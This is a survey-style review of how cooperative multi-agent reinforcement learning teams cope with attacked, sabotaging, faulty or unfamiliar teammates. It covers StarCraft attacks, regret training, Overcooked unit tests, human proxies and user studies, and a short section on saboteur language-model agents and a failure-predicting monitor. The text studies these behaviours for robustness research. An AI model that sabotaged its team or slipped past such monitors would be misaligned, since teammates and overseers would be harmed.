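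The ROMANCE training method keeps an archive of attackers that do a lot of damage in different ways, and trains the team against a changing selection of them. On several StarCraft maps, the resulting teams were at least as robust as teams trained with other methods, including under attack budgets they had not faced in training.

The proof is about the attacker and doesn't limit how much the team can lose. It also assumes a fixed method of forcing actions, and the action with the lowest estimated value is often not the most harmful one. The attack tests found that forcing this action against QMIX teams may only make a unit shuffle back and forth. A team that withstands this attacker can therefore still lose to one that forces more harmful actions.

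### Beliefs about who has defected

Engineers call a failure Byzantine if a component may do anything, through a fault or an attack, and the others don't know which component has failed. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a hidden type at the start of an episode. Agents of type 0 are loyal, while an adversary chooses every action for agents of type 1 throughout the episode.

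If $\theta$ lists all the types and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return under them, an *ex ante* robust team maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy and $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each combination of types before anyone has acted. An *ex interim* robust team replaces $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, the belief that an agent has formed from its history $H$. It can then cooperate with teammates who have behaved well and guard against those who haven't.

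A saboteur is harder to recognise when loyal partners also fail often. Suppose one partner in ten is malicious and drops 80 per cent of crates, while loyal partners drop 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one dropped crate raises the probability that a partner is malicious from 10 to 64 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent. If worn grippers make loyal partners drop half of their crates, two drops raise it only to 22 per cent.

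Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the policy based on beliefs does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as the policy based on prior probabilities. The proof assumes that the agents' beliefs converge on the truth. In a short episode they may converge too late, and a saboteur that acts normally until the decisive moment gives its teammates no evidence beforehand. The experiments also allow only one adversary, which stays adversarial from start to finish, so they don't test a teammate that works normally at first and then abandons the task.

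Exact updating would require each agent to have access to its teammates' policies. Li, Guo and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the types, using the true types as labels. They tested the method on a matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In each test they trained an attacker to control one agent, and repeated this for every agent.

In all three environments, the team with beliefs came close to the highest reward achievable under attack, so its regret was small. It did as well as a version that knew the true types. When nobody defected, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO, so its defence against traitors did not impair cooperation between loyal members.

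Replays of the StarCraft battles show the mistakes other teams made. In one, the traitor walked away and two of its three teammates followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. In a team trained the same way but without beliefs, two marines mistook the advancing traitor for help and retreated, leaving behind a badly wounded teammate, whom the enemy killed.

Li, Guo and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random, as a broken one might, along with noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all these conditions, the team with beliefs earned 5.81 per cent more than the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88 per cent more in foraging and 25.45 per cent more in StarCraft. With only two types, however, the model cannot represent a self-interested teammate whose help the team could win.

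### Coalitions and unexpected players

Game theorists usually give each player a separate payoff, which makes it possible to ask who would gain by deviating. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define two kinds of protection for a recommended joint strategy $\sigma$. It is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ players can deviate in a way that makes even one of its members better off. It is $t$-immune if no group $T$ of up to $t$ players can hurt anyone else, whatever strategies $\tau_T$ they use:

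$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ outside } T .$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and $\sigma_{-T}$ means that everyone outside $T$ follows the recommendation.

A game from the slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* shows how resilience differs from immunity. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. When all choose 0, no single player can gain by switching, but two can gain by switching together, so everyone choosing 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. It isn't 1-immune, because one player who chooses 1 by mistake reduces everyone's payoff to zero.

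A $(k,t)$-robust strategy is meant to combine both protections, so that a coalition of $k$ players cannot gain even if $t$ others behave arbitrarily. The printed definition compares only the payoffs of the coalition's members, so a designer who wants to protect everyone else must also require $t$-immunity.

The $t$ players need not be hostile. Abraham and colleagues mention faulty computers, bad network links, irrational users and altruists. A self-interested user of the file-sharing network Gnutella would share nothing. Almost 70 per cent of users did this, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

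Abraham and colleagues construct robust protocols for secret sharing, in which several players must combine their pieces of information to recover a secret. The version that needs neither cryptography nor knowledge of the players' exact payoffs requires more than $3(k+t)$ players, where $k$ is the number who may collude and $t$ is the number who may behave unexpectedly. A group of ten can therefore tolerate any mix of three such players. The guarantee assumes that messages arrive in synchronised rounds and that every player likes learning the secret at least as much as not learning it.

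For a team with one shared reward, resilience is easy in theory because no coalition can raise the return of an optimal joint policy, which makes the policy $k$-resilient for every $k$. Immunity is nearly impossible, since any member would have to be able to stop working without lowering the return. In the earlier warehouse example, two robots could handle at most 14 parcels after the third stopped, down from 20, so no policy could have made the team immune. A limit on the loss or the regret is a more reasonable requirement.

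### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures how much harm malicious players add to a group that is already selfish. The price of anarchy compares a selfish group with the best the same players could achieve by cooperating. The price of malice compares a selfish group that contains malicious players with an entirely selfish one. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

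They work this out for computers on a grid. Each owner either pays 1 for anti-virus software or risks a loss of $L$. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through all connected computers that lack protection. In a network of $n$ computers, an owner whose computer is in a connected cluster of $k_i$ unprotected computers expects to lose $Lk_i/n$. Malicious owners claim to have installed the software but haven't.

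With $n = 100$ and $L = 10$, an owner in a cluster of ten expects to lose 1, which is the price of the software, and so has no reason to buy it. Suppose a single computer separates two such clusters and its owner is lying. The two clusters and that computer then form one cluster of 21, and each of the 20 honest owners expects to lose 2.1.

Moscibroda and colleagues leave malicious players' own losses out of the total, because those players could otherwise raise it simply by hurting themselves. They also note that taxes and payments can make selfish players behave better but don't affect malicious ones, so the only defences are to keep malicious players out or limit the damage they can do.

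The result depends on what honest players know. If they don't suspect any liars, they underestimate their risk. If they know the number of liars and plan for the worst arrangement, they may protect themselves more, and the group can end up better off than with no liars. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor. It arises because selfish owners ignore the protection that their software gives to neighbours, so too few install it, and fear can lead more of them to do so. Agents that share one reward don't have this selfishness to correct, so in the crate task fear only stops A from lifting crates.

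A tester can make the same comparison with a trained team by putting an idle agent, a self-interested agent and a trained saboteur in the same position in turn and measuring the team's return. If the saboteur does little more damage than the idle agent, the team mainly needs a way to work with one fewer member. In the first StarCraft attack, for instance, an agent acting at random did most of the damage that an optimised attack did.

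### Worst-case partners and regret

A team's loss from a bad teammate $u$ has an unavoidable part and an avoidable part:

$$J(\pi, 0) - J(\pi, u) = \Big[J(\pi, 0) - \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', u)\Big] + \text{Reg}(\pi, u),$$

where $J(\pi, 0)$ is the return with a reliable partner. If A always takes crates to the near dock, a malicious partner lowers its total from 30 to −10, a loss of 40. Since nobody could deliver more than 10 parcels with that partner, 20 of the 40 were unavoidable and the other 20 are regret.

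Regret leaves out losses the agent could not have avoided, because it compares the agent's score only with the best score possible with the same partner. A partner that blocks everything, like the cook at the serving point, therefore causes no regret. Villin and colleagues rule out such partners by assuming that the agent's choices always affect the score, so they could train for worst-case return as well as regret.

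Training for the worst case had made Villin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma agent distrustful, but their cooking experiments turned out differently. In these experiments, two cooks each earn 20 points whenever either delivers a soup. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners to use in training the agent and ten more to test it. While learning to cook, these partners gave the other cook's reward a weight between −0.2 and 1.2, so their motives could range from mild spite to generosity.

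One training method favoured the partners with whom the agent scored lowest, and another favoured those with whom it had the highest regret. The table compares both methods with training on a uniform mix of partners and training with copies of the agent itself. The results are averages over two kitchens.

| Training method | Average, training partners | Lowest, training partners | Average, new partners | Lowest, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
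|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform mix | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Training for the worst case also gave the best average performance, even with the training partners, where training on the uniform mix should have done best. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing selection of partners worked like a curriculum and helped the agent learn faster. So worst-case training doesn't always produce distrust. But none of these partners aimed to make the team fail, and a cook who refused to cooperate would have earned little reward.

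The lowest score of the agent trained for worst-case return fell from 225.3 to 66.0 with new partners. The agent trained for regret had almost the same lowest score, and the difference between the two agents' largest regrets is within the variation between the three training runs.

Villin and colleagues prove that an exact solution to the worst-case problem has the highest possible minimum on the training partners. If every new partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner, the minimum can fall by at most $\epsilon T^2 \rho_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\rho_{\max}$ the largest reward in one step. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the minimum on the training partners was 3.00 and the bound on the fall was $0.5 \times 3^2 \times 5/2 = 11.25$. The guaranteed minimum with new partners is therefore −8.25, which is uninformative because the game's payoffs are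 never negative. The bound grows with the square of the episode's length, so it would be even less useful for a long shift.

### Training partners that sabotage

Searching for training partners that give an agent high regret can also produce saboteurs, which raise regret by working perfectly with their own ideal teammate and ruining the task with anyone else. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues designed ROTATE, which generates new training partners as the agent improves.

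The paper gives the example of a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its ideal teammate keeps away, so the pair scores highly from the start. If another teammate comes too close, the chef stops and nobody can finish a dish. A designer may have added the stop for safety, or the chef may have learned it because it raises regret.

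Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the goal used in training, not by the behaviour. A goal rewards sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming useless to every possible teammate in situations it reaches while training with the agent. A teammate in the kitchen should at first keep its distance, whatever the cause of the partner's behaviour. The cause matters in a longer test, because a safety rule stays the same when the agent adapts, while a partner that continues to train for regret may find a new way to stop the work.

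One remedy is to reward a partner for its score with its ideal teammate as well as for regret. If this score has weight $\lambda$, Wang and colleagues prove that it will be at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best score that any pair can reach and $R_{\min}$ the lowest to which a partner can hold the current agent. With $R_{\max} = 20$ parcels, $R_{\min} = 0$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, the partner and its ideal teammate will deliver at least 12. But the robot chef meets this requirement too, because the guarantee covers only episodes that the ideal teammate plays from the start.

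ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the situations that arise during play, including those the agent in training has caused. A partner that stops work in the kitchen then lowers its own competence score. The guarantee for this version holds on average over those situations, so it does not rule out sabotage in rare ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a five-step game where two agents choose among two cooperative actions and a sabotage action, which loses a point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximize regret only from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any situation.

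Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average score on all but one of six larger tasks, five in simulated kitchens and one in foraging. The exception was a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. Minimax Return, which trains agents against partners that minimise the score, did best there but worst in foraging and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone. Training against hostile partners seems to teach agents to work independently, which helps only where they can succeed without their partner.

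The 9 to 13 test partners for each task were all competent, so these scores measure how well an agent adapts to unfamiliar partners that work toward the shared goal, not how it would cope with a saboteur. Training with the most helpful partners didn't always produce the best agents. In one kitchen, agents did best with new partners when ROTATE gave competence a moderate weight, whereas in foraging, results kept improving with a higher weight.

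### Saboteurs and confused members in language-model teams

Teams of language models coordinate by talking, which gives a malicious member different ways to do harm. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams discuss how to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or at sea, then vote. When they gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the team's result hardly changed.

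The teams' tendency to compromise also weakened good advice. In other runs, one member of a team of four knew the experts' reasons for their ranking, and its teammates knew that it was the expert. The team's error was still 59 per cent higher than the expert's in the sea task and 82 per cent higher in the moon task. The gap grew with team size, and in the moon task it was larger when non-experts proposed middle positions more often. Pappu and colleagues suggest that this averaging also dilutes a saboteur's contribution, but they didn't test the explanation directly. The sabotage runs had no expert, so those teams may have had less accuracy to lose.

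A single member can do much more damage if it can act without the others' consent. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) studied a detective game in which language models share clues about a suspect. The "rogue" agents are confused rather than malicious. In one version, any member can end the game by making an accusation, even if it is only guessing.

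Barbi and colleagues trained a monitor to predict failure, mainly from how uncertain an agent was about its next choice, and restarted the discussion when failure seemed likely. With one restart allowed, the share of games solved rose by 4.1 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the version of the game. The largest gains they report are 17.4 per cent in the detective game and 20 per cent in a fishing game, for which they had only 20 test games. They looked for confusion, so their results don't show whether the monitor would catch a saboteur that is certain of its choices.

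Neither result is likely to carry over directly to teams trained by reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues suspect that language models compromise because their developers train them to be agreeable, and a MAPPO or QMIX team has had no such training. Most of these teams also have no discussion or vote that would let the other members overrule a bad one. All the agents act at once and the environment carries out every action, so if one robot parks across the dock, the other three can't cancel its move. A restart is just as hard to arrange, because robots can't undo a dropped crate the way language models can repeat a conversation.

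## Scripted and simulated human partners

A warehouse worker can be attentive, then distracted, then stubborn within a few hours. The bad teammates that researchers add to trained teams mostly behave the same way for a whole episode. Sensor noise is simpler still, because a simulator usually draws it afresh at each step, regardless of what the robots did earlier.

People respond to what they have seen the robots do. Person $k$ follows a policy $\pi^H_k(a \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything that person has seen by step $t$. The policy differs from one person to the next, and it changes as people gain experience with the robots. Suppose the robots always brake when someone steps in front of them. Within a week the workers learn that they can cut across the aisle, and robots that trained among cautious pedestrians brake throughout the shift. The partners in the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$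 therefore depend on the team under test, so a tester can't collect them all before choosing the team. Knott and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand how an agent will truly perform in use, because deploying the agent changes the situations it meets.

Zhou and colleagues list four challenges that people bring to multi-agent learning:

- Non-stationarity: people keep intervening while the system runs, and the experts who wrote the reward may later want something else.
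- Diversity: behaviour varies with geography, culture and belief, and a model of it should include the machines' influence on people.
- Heterogeneity: people hold different roles, work with different equipment and software, and need decisions at different intervals.
- Scale: the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of people and machines. With six actions each, a pair has 36 joint actions and a group of eight has almost 1.7 million.

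Most tests with simulated people pair one agent with one partner, so they address diversity far more than scale.

### Unit tests in a kitchen

Knott and colleagues first tested their *Overcooked* agents with human partners, but people varied so much that a clear result would have needed very large samples. They turned instead to unit testing, a software engineering practice in which a programmer specifies an input and the output it should produce. In their tests, the input is a kitchen situation that includes a partner, and the expected output is what a sensible cook would do within a time limit.

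| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup stands on a counter | Deliver it |
| Unusual state | A dish or onion that the agent needs lies on a counter | Pick it up |
| Unusual state | The agent holds the wrong object | Put it down |
| Unusual state | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on cooking |
| Unusual state | An unlikely number of objects lie on the counters | Carry on cooking |
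| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's work |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's work |

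These tests avoid the problem of the unbeatable adversary because a good agent can still succeed. For example, the blocking partner stands in front of a dispenser, but a spare object always lies on a counter.

Knott and colleagues developed the method on older kitchen layouts. They listed situations, watched trained agents play, and joined in, acting oddly to find more weaknesses. They then wrote the test suite for four new layouts: one with a corridor that only one cook can pass at a time, one large open room, one where the best route for objects runs through the centre, and one with the pots in the centre. Each situation has several versions with slightly different positions, because a trained agent may pass one and fail another. They ran each test for 50 rollouts and used the share that passed as the score.

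None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. Knott and colleagues built a planner by hand that lists the jobs, such as putting an onion in a pot, picks one and works out a path. It scored 86 per cent on unusual states, 95 per cent on partners and 75 per cent on partners with memory. These scores show that most of the tests can be passed, so much of the learned agents' failure was avoidable.

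The 75 per cent is odd, however, because the planner beat trained agents that have memory in their recurrent networks, while its own memory is limited to a rule that it moves at random when it has been stuck for a while. An agent must therefore be able to pass some of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has. For example, an agent that always does the most urgent unfinished job will take over from an idle cook without noticing that the cook is idle.

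### When test scores and reward disagree

For comparison, Knott and colleagues also paired every agent with 20 validation partners, half of them learned imitations of people and half planners, and averaged the reward. They then tried several changes to training to see whether the two measures agreed.

One change was to start training episodes from states that had occurred when two people played together. An agent that always starts from the same tidy kitchen soon finds a routine that works and never learns to handle stray dishes. The varied starts raised test scores in all but one combination of test category and training partner. Validation reward stayed level for agents trained with an imitation of a person but fell for those trained with a planner.

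A developer who looked only at reward would have dropped the varied starts. Validation games consist mostly of ordinary play, so a situation that comes up once in 100 games barely changes the average reward, but it can count as much as any other situation in the test suite. Averages in a sweep are hard to interpret for the same reason, because they depend on how much weight each situation gets. Since reward and the test score disagree, neither can replace the other. Knott and colleagues had no human results to compare the test score with, so their work doesn't establish that it is the better guide to performance with people.

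Adding planners to the training partners also inflated the validation reward. Agents that trained with ten imitations and ten planners earned much more validation reward than agents that trained with 20 imitations, but their test scores were about the same. The validation partners were the same half-and-half mixture, so the agents trained with the mixture had practised with both types. The whole gain in validation reward came from the layout with the narrow corridor.

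A later paper, *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why varied starting states matter so much in this game. The researchers trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself (self-play), and then paired them with one another (cross-play). In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies but 59 with each other. When the researchers repeated the training with starting states taken from cross-play games, the cross-play average rose to 140, even though each agent still practised only with its own copies.

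| Kitchen | Gap between self-play and cross-play, ordinary starts | Gap with varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

Much of the apparent difficulty with unfamiliar partners therefore comes from the unfamiliar situations those partners create. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since most of the gap in Coordination Ring remained. The varied starting states also came from games among the same agents that later met in the test, so agents might have coordinated less well with true strangers. Still, an agent may pass Knott and colleagues' partner tests simply because it knows the kitchen well.

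### Stand-ins for people

A human proxy is a scripted or learned policy that takes a person's place in training or testing. Knott and colleagues' 20 validation partners are examples. Researchers build proxies in three main ways, and each can give misleading results.

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. A network receives what a person saw and learns to give a high probability to what the person did next, by minimising

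$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

over recorded games. The recordings contain only the situations that people got into. When the clone makes a small mistake, it enters a situation with no examples, where it is likely to make a bigger one.

Knott and colleagues' best clones passed 21 per cent of the unit tests involving unusual states, 45 per cent of those involving partners and 29 per cent of those involving memory. The answers to these tests are obvious to a person, so the clones resemble people only in ordinary play. When an agent fails with a clone as its partner, the cause may be a mistake by the clone that no person would make.

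Knott and colleagues removed poor games in which the players seemed not to be engaged, which left 28 to 31 games for each kitchen. Removing them makes sense for teaching a clone to cook, but it excludes the inattentive people whose effect on robustness the 2023 survey recommended studying.

More data doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar situations. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from the others. The top score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. When the clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and in 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games.

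Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the clones by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The new policy minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{game}}$ is lower for policies that score well, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between skill and resemblance. The finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.34 per cent of games. They gave hints about as often as people do, but the two-player proxies predicted real players' moves 3 and 8 percentage points less accurately than their clones had. Some of the added skill came at the cost of resemblance.

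These proxies represent a narrow group of players. All the games came from one website whose players share a set of conventions, and the games that Dizdarević and colleagues published average more than 23 points. The proxies respond to their partner within a game, because their network takes in the history of play, but they don't carry anything over to the next game. A person who has lost twice to the same misunderstanding would probably change how they read hints. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that the proxies still have to play with real people before anyone can fully trust them.

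A planner with human weaknesses doesn't break down in unfamiliar situations as the clone does. Knott and colleagues gave theirs settings for how many jobs ahead it plans, how often it pauses, how readily it steps aside after a bump and how often it takes a poor route. When they fitted the settings to recorded games, the planner paused on an average of about 60 per cent of steps across the layouts, because people can't press keys as fast as the game runs. This version passed 81, 74 and 53 per cent of the tests in the three categories.

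However, the planner makes only the mistakes its designers gave it, and it has no setting for misreading the recipe or losing patience with a clumsy partner. Fitting also produced planners that were all much alike, so Knott and colleagues chose many settings by hand to get more variety. The range of behaviour in that population therefore reflects their judgement of how people differ, which they checked by playing with the planners themselves.

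The easiest method uses no human data. Researchers train many partners by reinforcement learning from different random seeds and keep some half-trained versions as beginners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, warn that test partners from the same procedure as the training partners will be too similar to them. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) nevertheless trains an agent with 16 such partners and tests it with a separate group from the same procedure.

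### Benchmarks with unfamiliar partners

ZSC-Eval creates partners with personal preferences. A preference is a bonus or penalty for some event, such as picking up a dish. If $\phi_t$ records which events happen at step $t$ and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the preferences, the partner learns from the reward

$$r_t + \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary team reward. Wang and colleagues limit the size and number of the preferences, and they keep $r_t$ in the sum to stop partners from sabotaging the team. A cook may hate carrying dishes but still wants soup served.

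They then train a best response to each partner, a policy that does as well as possible with that partner, and keep a set of partners whose best responses differ widely, because two cooks with different habits test the same skill if the best response to both is the same. An agent's score with a partner is its return divided by the best response's return with that partner.

Wang and colleagues also had people play in two kitchens with agents trained by five methods, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from simulated partners. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

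| Kitchen | ZSC-Eval partners | Cloned people | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Plain self-play came last with every kind of partner, human or simulated, which raises every correlation except the perfect one. Without it, the Counter Circuit correlations would be 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80. The −0.80 means that self-play partners ranked the other four methods in almost the reverse of their order with human partners. ZSC-Eval did well here, but two kitchens and four closely matched methods are a small sample. A random ordering of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ordering exactly.

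Its summary score, the interquartile mean, can hide failures because it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. If an agent scores 0.9 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five, its interquartile mean is 0.9, the same as if it had scored 0.9 with all 20. Wang and colleagues recommend also publishing the interquartile range, but that leaves out the lowest quarter too.

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use a wider range of partners. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and a wrong dish can lose points, so the cooks have to communicate. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces four families of scripted cooks for these kitchens, ranging from one that contributes very little to one that does nearly everything. *JaxAHT* (2026) combines scripted, trained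 and human-derived partners for *Overcooked*, Hanabi and a foraging game. Its human data for foraging come from 180 people.

| Benchmark | Least cooperative partner | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval, by Wang and colleagues | A cook with unusual preferences who still wants soup served | In simulated football, six methods reach 0.66 to 0.81 of the best response and self-play 0.20 |
| Hanabi challenge, by Dizdarević and colleagues | A proxy for a skilled player | The best two-player agent averages 21.04 points, compared with 22.76 for the proxies themselves |
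| New kitchens, by Gessler and colleagues | A cook with its own private signals | In one kitchen, self-play pairs score 145, but the best method averages 6 with strangers |
| Scripted cooks, by Jing and colleagues | A cook who contributes very little | With this partner, two learned agents score zero or below in 11 of 12 results on familiar layouts |
| *JaxAHT* | A competent but unknown teammate, by assumption | No method is best on every task |

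None of these benchmarks includes a partner that works against the team. The scripted cook of Jing and colleagues comes closest to a non-cooperative teammate, but it is passive rather than hostile. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests partners that can't handle vegetables, can't chop or deliver, or can't handle plates or deliver. A joint planner controls them, so they help as much as their limited abilities allow.

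Jing and colleagues tested sequence models that take the record of play so far as a prompt and are meant to adapt to a new partner without further training. The agents learned from games with 80 trained partners and were then tested with the scripted ones. With the most capable scripted cook, both agents scored 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens. An agent acting at random scored 35 to 40 in the same kitchens with the same cook, so the cook had earned nearly all the points.

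With the least helpful cook, the two agents scored −18.0 and −23.4 in one kitchen, where the random agent scored 0. We don't know the best achievable return with this partner, but it is at least 0, so the agents' regret was at least 18.0 and 23.4. Their returns hardly rose during the games. Longer memories, larger networks and information about the partner's actions didn't change this pattern.

*JaxAHT* provides evidence that regret estimates tend to be too low. It estimates the best achievable return with each partner by training a policy specially for that partner. Agents that had practised with many different partners sometimes beat that policy, probably because some partners are hard to learn from when they are the only training partner. *JaxAHT* raised its estimates of the best return accordingly, but a still better policy may exist. Some of the methods it compares use such estimates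 to choose training partners, so the error can affect training as well as testing.

Most benchmark partners don't learn during the test. Jing and colleagues keep theirs fixed to isolate the agent's ability to adapt. *ConventionPlay* (2026) adds partners that can adapt. They have learned to work with several fixed conventions, and the agent must find out which ones its partner knows. This is closer to how two people work out who goes first. But these partners also finish learning before the test, so they can't develop a new habit in response to the agent, as the workers in the aisle did.

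*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) suggests that methods designed for a broad range of teammates, including uncooperative ones, may perform worse when success depends on each player keeping strictly to a role.

### What hand-written tests leave out

A failed unit test shows a developer exactly what went wrong, for example that the agent kept holding an onion while its partner was closer to the pot. The developer can rerun the same situation after every change to training. Fifty rollouts are enough to find large weaknesses, but at that number a score of 65 per cent on a single test has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. Comparing similar agents therefore requires more rollouts, which take little compute in a simulator.

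Developers can also fit an agent to published tests. Dizdarević and colleagues guard against this by keeping their proxies on a server. Each team must register and then gets one run of 1,000 games.

The harder limitation is that the tests cover only what their designers thought of or came across, so a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust, as Knott and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the suite checks whether an agent takes over from a partner who has stopped working, but not whether it hands the work back when the partner returns. A person who comes back from a phone call to an agent that keeps getting in the way may be worse off than with one that had simply waited. The suite also doesn't include a partner that cooperates for a while and then sabotages the work, such as by hiding the dishes.

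Knott and colleagues left out of their tests situations where people could disagree about the right response. In one example, a pot needs another onion, the soup will need a dish, and the partner's hands are empty. The agent could fetch the onion or the dish, depending on which the partner prefers to get. Knott and colleagues found such cases relatively rare and suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions.

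But these are the cases where coordination matters most. If the agent and its partner both fetch an onion, both actions would pass the more lenient test, but nobody has brought a dish. A tester could instead let the game continue with several different partners and measure the agent's regret with each. One partner could prefer onions, another could prefer dishes, and a third could wait to see what the agent does.

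## Studies with human participants

Researchers have to let people play with the trained agents to find out whether a simulated partner resembles people. In a user study, each participant usually plays with several agents in random order. The researchers record the team's score and ask the participant to rate or rank the agents.

### Scores, ratings and shares of the work

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) reports an early study in which 25 people played *Overcooked* with four learned agents. One agent, CoMeDi, had learned from eight conventions, which are different ways for two cooks to divide the work. In training, each new convention earned reward for working well with copies of itself and badly with earlier conventions.

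Like a search for high regret, this goal can produce agents that sabotage their partners. A cook can put a plate where only a copy of itself would pick it up, and stop working if the partner leaves it there. To prevent this in CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues also rewarded each convention for cooking well when it continued from situations that a mixture of partners had produced.

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, CoMeDi averaged 3.68 points with people, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained without its protection against sabotage and 2.08 for one trained by plain self-play. Practice with partners that could sabotage the game therefore seems to have been poor preparation for playing with ordinary people. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, a little less than with CoMeDi (p = 0.045).

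Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which convention each person followed most often. Twenty people mainly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. Nobody mainly followed any of the other five, and nobody kept to one convention throughout.

The most informative recent study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), is larger, with 73 participants recruited online. Each person played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six training methods, in one of two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues drew each agent at random from eight trained with different seeds, to avoid judging a method by one lucky training run. After every game, participants rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5.

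The new method, CECP, trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens and makes it predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. To predict this well, the agent has to anticipate its partner. CECP had the highest average score with people, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. It had never trained in either of the two kitchens where it was tested with people, while four of the five other agents had trained in the kitchens where they were tested.

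CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, but its predictions were less accurate in games with lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent predicts its partner least accurately when the partner is struggling. A bad start to the game could also cause both the low scores and the poor predictions.

A team's score can also hide a change in who does the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a human-AI *Overcooked* study in which pairs kept delivering about the same number of dishes per game while the shares delivered by the person and the agent changed. This could happen because the agent makes up for a partner who is losing interest, or because the person works around a clumsy agent.

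Short games leave little time for people and agents to adapt to each other. Participants in *CooT* (2025) played at about five steps a second, so a 200-step game took 40 seconds. If Zhang and colleagues' games ran at that speed, their 73 participants together spent about 49 minutes with each method. *CooT* gave its 36 participants eight consecutive games with each agent so that both sides could adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games for the same reason and asked participants about workload and trust as well as coordination.

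### Habits too rare for the sample

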